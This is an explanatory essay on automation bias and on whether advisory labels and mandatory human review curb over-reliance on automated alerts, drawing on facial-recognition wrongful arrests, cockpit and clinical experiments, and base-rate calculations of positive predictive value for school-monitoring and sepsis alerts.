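# Do advisory labels and mandatory human review reduce over-reliance on automated alerts?

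## Alerts, errors and the two safeguards

An automated alert is a machine's message that an event needing attention may be happening. Smoke detectors, heart monitors, aircraft collision-warning systems, cameras that scan for guns in schools and police facial recognition software all produce alerts. Many of these alerts are wrong. Organisations that use them commonly add two safeguards aimed at the people who respond to them. An advisory label is text or a grade attached to an alert to show that it is advice, may be wrong or needs checking. Mandatory review is a rule that a person must confirm or reject the alert before action follows. Evidence is needed to determine whether either safeguard makes people less likely to follow a wrong alert.

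A 2025 case in New York had both safeguards. In February, a cleaner at a Manhattan building reported that a man who made deliveries nearby had exposed himself to her there. He was about 5 feet 6 inches tall and, she thought, weighed about 160 pounds. According to The New York Times' *How the N.Y.P.D.’s Facial Recognition Tool Landed the Wrong Man ...* (2025), an investigator ran a still from surveillance video through software that finds the most similar faces in a database of arrest photographs. An examiner chose one candidate, Trevis Williams, and wrote a report with a warning that he was only a "possible match" and that this alone was "not probable cause to arrest". Detectives then showed the woman six photographs, including his, and she picked it. Police arrested Williams in April, and he spent more than two days in jail. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds, and location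 data put his phone about 12 miles away at the time of the offence. The case was dismissed in July.

A police spokesman said that the department never relies on face recognition alone for an arrest, and that the woman's identification supplied the evidence for the charge. On that account everybody kept to the rules: the match carried its label, and a person confirmed it. The wrong man went to jail all the same. (A search that an investigator asks for is not an alarm in the everyday sense, but it does an alarm's work, since it points to one person and invites action.)

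### From a score to an alert

Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or a no. In live face recognition, street cameras scan passers-by, and software computes how closely each face resembles the faces on a police watchlist. Somebody has to choose the score at or above which the system raises an alert. Some British police systems disregard any similarity score under 0.6, while the National Physical Laboratory, which tests the software, recommends 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. London's Metropolitan Police raised their minimum from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. South Wales Police also use 0.64 and allow a lower figure only "with a full rationale". A score has meaning only for the algorithm that produced it, and Essex Police have used a threshold of 55 with software from a different supplier, Corsight AI.

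Once the cut-off is fixed, every case the system looks at ends in one of four ways.

| | Event really present | Event absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System raises an alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **System stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that produce an alert, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that produce an alert, or false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct silences. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, because every case that triggered an alert before still does, and others may too. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses. A cut-off can eliminate both errors only if the scores of real events and non-events don't overlap.

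The scores of correct and false matches do overlap. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the official summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Because brothers often look alike, a cut-off high enough to prevent the false alert for Thompson might also have prevented a correct alert for his brother.

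Field records usually fill only part of the table. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* reports a Metropolitan Police director as saying that the force scanned more than 3 million faces in the twelve months to September 2025 and had 10 false alerts. That is a false-alarm rate of roughly one in 300,000. Nobody can calculate the sensitivity from the same records, because they omit wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. The false-alarm rate is also different from the share of alerts that are false. The share of alerts that are true is called the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all monitored cases in which the event is present.

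Whether a face search produces an alert can depend on who runs it. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the public defenders who represented Williams, describes how the police unit that normally runs face searches found no match for the man in the video. A few hours later, the detective had a possible match from a different unit. The lawyers do not know why the results differed, but they suspect that the second unit either altered something to get a result or searched other photographs. The detective had both results for the same footage and acted on the possible match.

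### Following alerts and trusting silence

Over-reliance means giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify. A wrong action is not always over-reliance. If a fire alarm is nearly always right and nothing in the building suggests otherwise, people who leave during a false alarm have acted reasonably. Thompson's face resembled a wanted man's, so it is hard to fault the officers who first stopped him for asking questions. The detectives in New York, by contrast, had a description that differed from the man they arrested by eight inches in height and 70 pounds in weight.

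Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated output in place of one's own checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert although other available information contradicts it. One of the study's examples, which did not involve artificial intelligence, is the wrongful prosecution of 736 UK sub-postmasters for embezzlement because of a faulty Post Office accounting system. People found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the program was broken. An omission error is missing an event because the system raised no alert. The study's example is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver had been watching a film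 and the driver-assistance software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

Both errors come from relying on the machine, but one happens when an alert sounds and people check too little, and the other when no alert sounds for a long time and people stop looking. A person may be prone to only one of them. For example, a nurse who has learnt that a monitor often gives false alarms but never misses a real emergency may well, with good reason, doubt each alarm and relax completely in between.

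Advisory labels and mandatory reviews both depend on an alert. When the system raises none, there is nothing to label or review, so neither safeguard acts directly on omission errors. Both could still have an indirect effect. A label that reminds staff how fallible the detector is could make them watch more closely when there are no alerts, and a review that takes up their time could make them watch less closely. An experiment that measures only what people do after an alert cannot show whether either effect occurs.

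The safeguards are different when people wrongly assume that no alert means no danger. The driver in the 2016 crash had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, which concerned his attention rather than the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software to add more prominent visual alerts, extra checks when the driver turns on the steering feature, and suspension from the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. In 2024, Kahn and colleagues found that the effect of these changes was still unclear and that the written instructions were easy to ignore.

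People's responses to alerts also change with experience. Alert fatigue is a weaker, slower or more automatic response after many alerts that needed no action. The definition includes automatic responses because a fatigued reviewer can fail by confirming every alert as easily as by dismissing every alert.

### What a label and a review are supposed to do

A label can lead people to give an alert less weight, so that a weak match no longer outweighs strong contrary evidence. Or it can prompt them to check the alert and decide based on what they find, without discounting it beforehand. The wording that police use is aimed mostly at checking. Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told CBS News that the software produces a list of possible leads, leaving police to investigate independently. He thinks officers often mistake a match for confirmation.

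Advisory labels may fail partly because they compete with everything else on the page. In a Florida case, a police officer's notes recorded a "93% match" between a suspect and a man named Dillon, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*. The department's policy described such results as investigative leads. The score measures how similar two images are, so an innocent person who resembles the suspect can score highly, but it looks like a probability of guilt. A reader who takes it as one has little reason to heed a label saying that the result is only a lead.

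Mandatory review is valuable when it adds evidence that does not share the machine's mistake. The photo line-up in the Williams case did this poorly. The software had searched for the faces most like the one in the video. If the real offender's picture was not in the collection, the best candidate could only be a lookalike, and asking the victim whether he resembled the offender tested the same resemblance again. Her confidence therefore added much less than it seemed to. The Legal Aid Society calls the procedure unduly suggestive, and Karen Newirth, a lawyer who specialises in eyewitness identification, told The New York Times that joining the two methods "compounds the problem". In the Florida case, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) likewise alleges that a false match tainted the photo array. These arguments all come from one side, but their logic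 does not depend on who makes them.

Police in New York could have sought better evidence. The woman had described the man as an Amazon worker who delivered around her building, but police never asked Amazon who he was. The company said it would have cooperated. Police in Detroit and Indiana may not put someone in a line-up on the basis of a face match until other evidence, such as fingerprints, DNA or phone data, connects that person to the crime. New York has no such rule. A requirement that a person confirm the match can therefore mean either a second look at the same resemblance or a separate inquiry, and there is no reason to expect the two to work equally well.

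People can also respond to the same alert in opposite ways. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota after a match from Clearview AI, a face-search company. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that her lawsuit alleges police in Fargo sought a warrant on the match alone, while police in neighbouring West Fargo reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. The complaint adds that vendors print disclaimers on these products and that West Fargo's policy forbids relying on them alone, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Fargo has since acknowledged investigative errors. If the allegations are true, both departments had the same disclaimer, so the difference in their responses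 may have come from West Fargo's policy or from the individual officers.

### How to tell whether a safeguard works

An override is a person's decision to reject or dismiss an alert. More overrides are not necessarily an improvement, because when someone rejects a correct alert, nobody deals with a real event. Kahn and colleagues include a military case, the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, in which a bias against the automation did the harm. A safeguard therefore works only if it increases people's rejections of wrong alerts more than their rejections of correct ones.

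"As many" has to refer to the share of each kind of alert, because raw counts can make a label look better than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system raises 100 alerts, 80 wrong and 20 right, and that staff act on all of them. After a warning label is added, they reject 20 wrong alerts and 5 right ones. They avoid four errors for each good alert lost, but they have rejected a quarter of each kind, which they could expect to do by dismissing a quarter of all alerts at random. If they had instead rejected 40 wrong alerts and 2 right ones, which is half of the wrong alerts and a tenth of the right ones, the label would have passed, whether staff had found new evidence or had only begun to act on doubts they already had.

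Ignoring a quarter of alerts indiscriminately can save money if most alerts are wrong and acting on them is expensive. But ignoring all of them would then save more, and the fault lies in the detector or its cut-off. The consequences of acting and of not acting determine the action threshold, which is the probability of a true event above which acting is the better choice. It is low for taking a second look at a passer-by and should be very high for holding someone overnight in a cell. A safeguard that passes the test may still do more harm than good where missing a single event would be catastrophic.

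How often officers followed false alerts also depends on whether one counts checks or arrests. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports eight false identifications by the Metropolitan Police's live system, slightly fewer than the ten above, and says that four of them led police to check the person. The force says that no false alert has ever led to an arrest.

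The override rate, the share of all alerts that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure for an organisation to produce, but a low rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors. A very accurate system should seldom be overridden. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts a year, ten of them false. Reviewers who reject only the ten false alerts will override 1 per cent, and so will reviewers who accept all ten and reject ten good alerts instead. Reviewers who never look at the screen will override none. A high rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from careful reviewers with a bad detector or from tired reviewers with a good one.

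Separating these cases requires knowing which alerts were true from a source other than the reviewer's decision. Experimenters can arrange that by planting wrong alerts among right ones. Police forces mostly cannot, and some do not try. New York's department, for example, runs thousands of face searches a year and keeps no tally of successes and failures. Lawsuits do not provide the missing data. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests that followed a face match, but these came to light because the human check failed. A detective who correctly rejects a match, for instance because the man is eight inches too tall, has no reason to publicize it.

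## Why people follow wrong alerts and miss what alerts miss

Experimenters who plant wrong alerts know which ones are wrong, so they can count both commission and omission errors. Much of the early work of this kind concerned cockpits. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simplified simulator on a 1990s desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events occurred 100 times over eight flights of just over eight minutes each. Half the students had a monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and displayed the action to take. The experimenters told them that the aid could give faulty information or miss an event, but that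 the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18, so ordinary inattention cannot explain most of the omissions. On six other events, the aid displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

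The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who did not. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided students got 83.03 right and the unaided students 71.85, a gain of about 11. By subtraction, on the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong, the aided students got 5.64 right and the unaided students 11.83, a loss of about 6. At those rates, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events. That estimate assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, though shutting down the wrong engine is much worse than radioing a position late. It also assumes that people do not change their behaviour as the aid gets worse. Neither assumption is safe outside a laboratory.

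Oddly, the unaided students did better on the 12 critical events than on the ordinary ones, where they got only about 82 per cent right. Skitka counted any response to a silent event, even the wrong button, as noticing it, which may partly explain the difference. Skitka scored both groups this way, so the scoring does not explain the gap between them.

The students who relied on the aid underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it announced about 81 per cent of events and gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. They already believed the aid could be wrong, so a warning label to that effect would have given them no new information. It is unclear whether a still lower opinion of the aid would have protected them. In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, but she describes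 the opposite relationship in her text.

Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and the gauges made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the flights, when a student who had followed the aid for an hour might well describe it that way.

### Not looking, or looking and discounting

A student who followed a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, which Skitka calls "short-circuited analysis", or may have seen it but given the aid's message more weight, which Skitka calls discounting. The flight task could not show which happened because it recorded the students' responses but not what they looked at.

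Skitka therefore gave another 70 students a written scenario in which they were piloting a twin-engine airliner and heard a loud bang and smelled smoke. The computer displayed a fire warning for engine 1 and a recommendation to shut it down, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, while she varied the reliability of the computer, the reliability of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. The computer and the gauges were each right 50 per cent, 80 per cent or a higher percentage of the time. The report lists the highest value as 90 per cent in some places and 99 per cent in others.

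She scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The design was balanced, so people with no preference for either source should average zero. The average was 0.01. When either source was more reliable, the great majority chose it. When they were equally reliable, the choices split about evenly. The distance to the airport made no difference.

These students had the contrary evidence in front of them, with its reliability stated, and did not discount it. Skitka infers that the students in the flight task had failed to look at the gauges. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because the scenario removed the joystick task and the time pressure as well as the need to look. It shows that people can weigh conflicting readings, but not what people did when they were busy. Both sources in the scenario also recommended action, whereas the gauges in the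 flight task often indicated that no action was needed when the aid called for a button press. Skitka examined this difference in two further scenarios, set in a car and a nuclear plant.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which some people made commission errors, meaning they followed wrong advice, after consulting all the information they needed to avoid them. Researchers have called this "looking but not seeing". Failure to check the information therefore cannot fully explain why people follow wrong alerts.

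What an advisory label or a mandatory review needs to do depends on which explanation is correct. If people have not looked at the contrary evidence, the safeguard must show it to them. A warning beside the alert does this only if readers then check, which is the step they were already skipping. In another of Skitka's experiments, the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not reduce commission errors. A review screen that puts the gauge reading next to the alert should help more, while one that shows only the alert and a confirm button should help very little.

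If people look at the evidence but discount it, showing it to them is not enough, and the safeguard must change how much weight they give it. It might state how often alerts of this type turn out to be true, or require the reviewer to judge the evidence before seeing the alert. In the Williams case, the detectives may never have compared the witness's description with Williams's record, or they may have noticed the eight-inch discrepancy and decided that the witness was a poor judge of height.

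### Wrong advice in medicine

Undergraduates in a simulator have no professional training and nothing at stake. Several research groups have run a harder test in medicine by deliberately including errors in the advice they gave doctors or medical students.

Lyell and colleagues came closest to the NASA design. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was plainly unsafe for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the unsafe drug for another three, and flagged a safe drug instead of the unsafe one for the remaining three. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check them in a drug reference, which every alert linked to.

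| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed the unsafe drug** | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| **Withheld the safe drug** | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped students greatly. But a false alert led them to withhold a safe medicine in nearly two-thirds of cases, even though they could check the alert on the screen and had been told to do so. Those instructions amounted to an advisory label given once, at the start. Because every student received them, the experiment cannot show whether they prevented some errors, only that many remained. The alerts also deserved less trust than the researchers' description suggested, since half of the alerts the experiment was designed to produce were false.

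False alerts may explain part of the rise in missed drugs, from 49.1 to 77.8 per cent. Whenever the software failed to flag the unsafe drug, it also raised a false alert about another one. A student who removed the flagged drug may have thought she had found the problem and stopped searching. A student who correctly dismissed the alert would still have needed to check the rest of the list.

Qualified doctors are vulnerable too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, and Sánchez (2026) describes the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product.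 The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced readers graded 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent, and for very experienced readers, 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

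These drops overstate the harm from bad advice, because the higher figure in each pair includes any benefit from good advice. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and that the readings had no consequences for patients. But the artificially high error rate may not have exaggerated the effect, since readers who noticed so many mistakes should have become more suspicious of the advice.

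The radiologists had the contrary evidence, the image itself, on the screen throughout. But an image needs more interpretation than a gauge, and a suggestion might affect how closely a reader examines it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also fixed their eyes on those cases less often and for less time. It seems that readers looked less when the software failed to flag a cancer, as the first explanation would predict, although ten readers is a very small sample and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with errors.

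A language model gives its advice as a written diagnosis, and a doctor can choose whether to ask for it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomized trial in Pakistan that set out to measure how far physicians defer to such advice from ChatGPT-4o. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

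In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. About 70 per cent of physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

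Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the gap on the other three was about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap comes from losing good advice. It also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it cannot show whether the course helped, only that the course did not make the physicians immune to bad advice.

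Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller figure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. They counted automation bias only where an expert had been right alone and then switched to a wrong answer after bad advice. This happened at a rate of 7 per cent, and the AI improved performance overall. This does not contradict the radiologists' results, because the measure leaves out experts who would have been wrong anyway, and an expert estimating a percentage can move part of the way towards bad advice more easily than a radiologist choosing a category. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of medical studies in which faulty decision support made a wrong judgement 26 per cent more likely.

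The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. This is usually sensible when the two estimates are independent and of similar quality. It becomes over-reliance when the AI's figure clearly doesn't match the image and the expert still moves halfway towards it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on decisions made with faulty algorithmic scores, lists complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that may increase over-reliance. The medical results only partly support a link with workload. Time pressure did not make the pathologists' reversals more frequent, but it moved their answers further from the truth. The medical students did no worse with wrong alerts when they had eight drugs to prescribe instead of three, or when the researchers interrupted them.

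Confidence is a poor guide to which decisions are wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5 per cent of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and 40.0 per cent when it was incorrect. They tended to be more confident with the software on, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Their confidence was not related to whether the software was right. A reviewer's confidence in confirming an alert may therefore be weak evidence that the alert is true.

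### People who do not defer to the machine

Three experiments on public-sector decisions found no automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and they gave it no more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction from either source when it matched a stereotype, such as a prediction of poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. It found neither automation bias nor an effect of stereotypes. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, but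 the experiment cannot establish that because it was run only afterwards.

These results are evidence against the idea that people trust machines more than they trust other people. They are weaker evidence against over-reliance, because the comparison was with human advice, and someone who accepts both kinds of advice uncritically has still failed to check. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. If people defer to advice in general, a label that only identifies a message as machine-made is unlikely to change much. The participants in the public-sector experiments were also given the conflicting evidence, like the students in the airplane scenario, and Skitka's explanation predicts little bias under those conditions.

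Other research has found people giving machines too little weight, a tendency usually called algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes it as preferring human judgement even when the evidence clearly shows that the algorithm is more accurate. The paper says that whether people rely on machines too much or too little depends on the type of task and the level of automation. A possible example of algorithm aversion comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent on written cases, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their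 first impression. Poor prompting is another possible explanation, and the trial did not measure either.

People can distrust an aid and still over-rely on it. The students in the flight task underrated their aid but followed it anyway, perhaps because they were putting their effort into the joystick instead of checking. People also differ in how often they side with an aid. In the airplane scenario, the average was almost exactly zero, but the students fell into two clusters. One sided with the computer in about 12 of the 18 choices, and the other sided with the gauges about as often.

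A label warning that an alert may be wrong could lead an officer who over-relies on the software to check a bad match, but it could also give a colleague who already distrusts the software another reason to reject a good one. In a department with enough distrustful officers, the label could increase rejections of correct alerts as much as rejections of wrong ones, even though it worked as intended on the over-reliant officers.

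## What an alert means when true events are rare

In the medical experiments, the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong, but in a working system, the share of alerts that are true depends on the system's error rates and on how rare the event is. If the event is very rare, nearly all of the alerts can be false even when the error rates are low.

### From error rates to positive predictive value

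Three numbers determine the positive predictive value (PPV): the sensitivity *s*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *p*. Suppose a system monitors N cases. Real events make up p·N of them, and the system raises an alert for a share *s* of these, which gives s·p·N true alerts. The remaining (1 − p)·N cases are non-events, and a share *f* of them set off false alerts, which gives f·(1 − p)·N. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts cancels N and leaves

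PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which here converts the probability of an alert given a real event into the probability of a real event given an alert.

In an invented example, a school district's software scans 1,000,000 student messages, of which 100 are real threats. It flags 90 per cent of the threats, which makes 90 true alerts, and 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless messages, which makes 9,999 false alerts. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of 0.9 per cent.

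Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a medical test that gives the right result for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Most people expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

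An alert from the school software is still informative, because it raises the chance that a message is a threat from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112. That may well justify reading the message again, but it hardly justifies sending police to a student's home.

Overall accuracy is misleading for such a system. The software classifies 99 per cent of messages correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.99 per cent correctly and miss every threat. The absence of an alert also adds little reassurance when threats are rare. About 1 in 99,000 unflagged messages is a threat, but the risk was only 1 in 10,000 before the software checked.

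### Why the false-alarm rate matters so much

With the sensitivity held at 90 per cent, the positive predictive value changes as follows.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10,000** | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| **1 in 1,000** | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| **1 in 100** | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth raises an alert's positive predictive value about as much as making the event ten times as common. Improving sensitivity raises it far less. If the school software caught all 100 threats, its positive predictive value would rise only from 0.89 to 0.99 per cent, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 1.8 per cent.

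The ratio of true to false alerts, (s/f) × (p/(1 − p)), shows why. Doubling *s* or halving *f* doubles this ratio, but a sensitivity of 90 per cent cannot double, while the false-alarm rate can keep falling. A detector that caught only a tenth of threats would have much more to gain from better sensitivity.

Suppose the school district raised the cut-off, reducing the software's false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and its sensitivity to 60 per cent. The positive predictive value would rise to 5.7 per cent, but the software would miss 40 threats instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed threat is compared with a false alarm.

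Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. His example was a small installation with a couple of dozen users that logged a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day left traces in ten records each, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a positive predictive value of about two-thirds. If it caught only 70 per cent, the value would be 58 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the value would fall to about 2 per cent even with perfect detection. He concluded that these systems are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms.

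He compared published test results with that standard and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. By his estimate, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been true. A few other detectors came close to what he required. The base rate was his own assumption, and the results are now 25 years old. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more data without a matching increase in attacks. Any organisation that extends its monitoring to places where the event is less likely has the same problem, because the base rate falls and a larger share of the alerts are false.

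### Adding a reviewer

Suppose the school district now has a reviewer confirm or reject each of the 10,089 alerts. If the reviewer confirms 90 per cent of the true alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, 81 true alerts and about 500 false ones are passed on. The share of alerts that are true rises from 0.9 to 14 per cent, but about six out of seven confirmed alerts are still false. The reviewer has also rejected nine real threats, in addition to the ten the software missed.

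A more deferential reviewer confirms 95 per cent of the true alerts and half of the false ones. He passes on about 86 true alerts and 5,000 false ones, so only 1.7 per cent of the alerts he confirms are true. His review counts as a working safeguard because it rejects a much larger share of the false alerts than of the true ones, but when events are this rare, such a review can still leave the alerts far too unreliable to act on.

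At two minutes an alert, either review takes about 336 hours, or more than eight 40-hour weeks. A real threat comes up about once every four hours of reading. The figures for the careful reviewer are based on her staying attentive throughout, which long runs of false alarms make less likely.

They also depend on her mistakes being independent of the software's. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 5 per cent of ordinary harmless messages will probably do worse on flagged ones, because the software has picked out the harmless messages that look most like threats. Suppose 2,500 of the 9,999 false alerts are jokes, song lyrics or lines from stories that read exactly like threats out of context. If she sees only the flagged text, she cannot tell them from real threats, so she confirms 90 per cent of them, or 2,250. She also confirms 5 per cent of the other false alerts, or 375. She still confirms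 81 true alerts, so 3 per cent of the alerts she confirms are true, instead of 14 per cent. If all the false alerts were of this kind, she would confirm 90 per cent of true and false alerts alike, and the positive predictive value would still be 0.9 per cent after 336 hours of work.

Fortune (2025) reports that Gaggle, a company that monitors students' school accounts, alerted the district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. A reviewer who opens the assignment can see why the student wrote the flagged sentence, which the sentence alone may not show. The positive predictive value, a little over a third, is far higher than in the invented example, but it depends on the officials' judgement. The false-alarm rate is unknown without a count of the messages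 scanned. According to Fortune, companies seldom disclose how often their alerts are false, so the public learns this only where schools keep track themselves.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 per cent. The model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12 per cent. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33 per cent.

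Even the true alerts often gave doctors little information. The model correctly flagged only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, fewer than 3 in every 100 alerts. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. They set the cut-off in each system so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

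| Health system | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **University of Michigan** | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| **Oregon Health & Science University** | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| **Emory Healthcare** | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| **MetroHealth** | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The second version was better than the first everywhere. At the same sensitivity, the first version's positive predictive value ranged from 7 to 14 per cent. The 2021 results are still relevant. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while organisations running 731 hospitals used the second.

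Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but MetroHealth's alerts were more often correct because its false-alarm rate was much lower. If Michigan had matched that rate, its positive predictive value would have been about 39 per cent.

At Michigan, the new version had nearly double the sensitivity of the old one at about the same false-alarm rate. Positive predictive value rose only from 12 to 13 per cent because sepsis was rarer in the later sample. At the earlier base rate, the new version's positive predictive value would have been about 20 per cent. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one also included emergency department visits.

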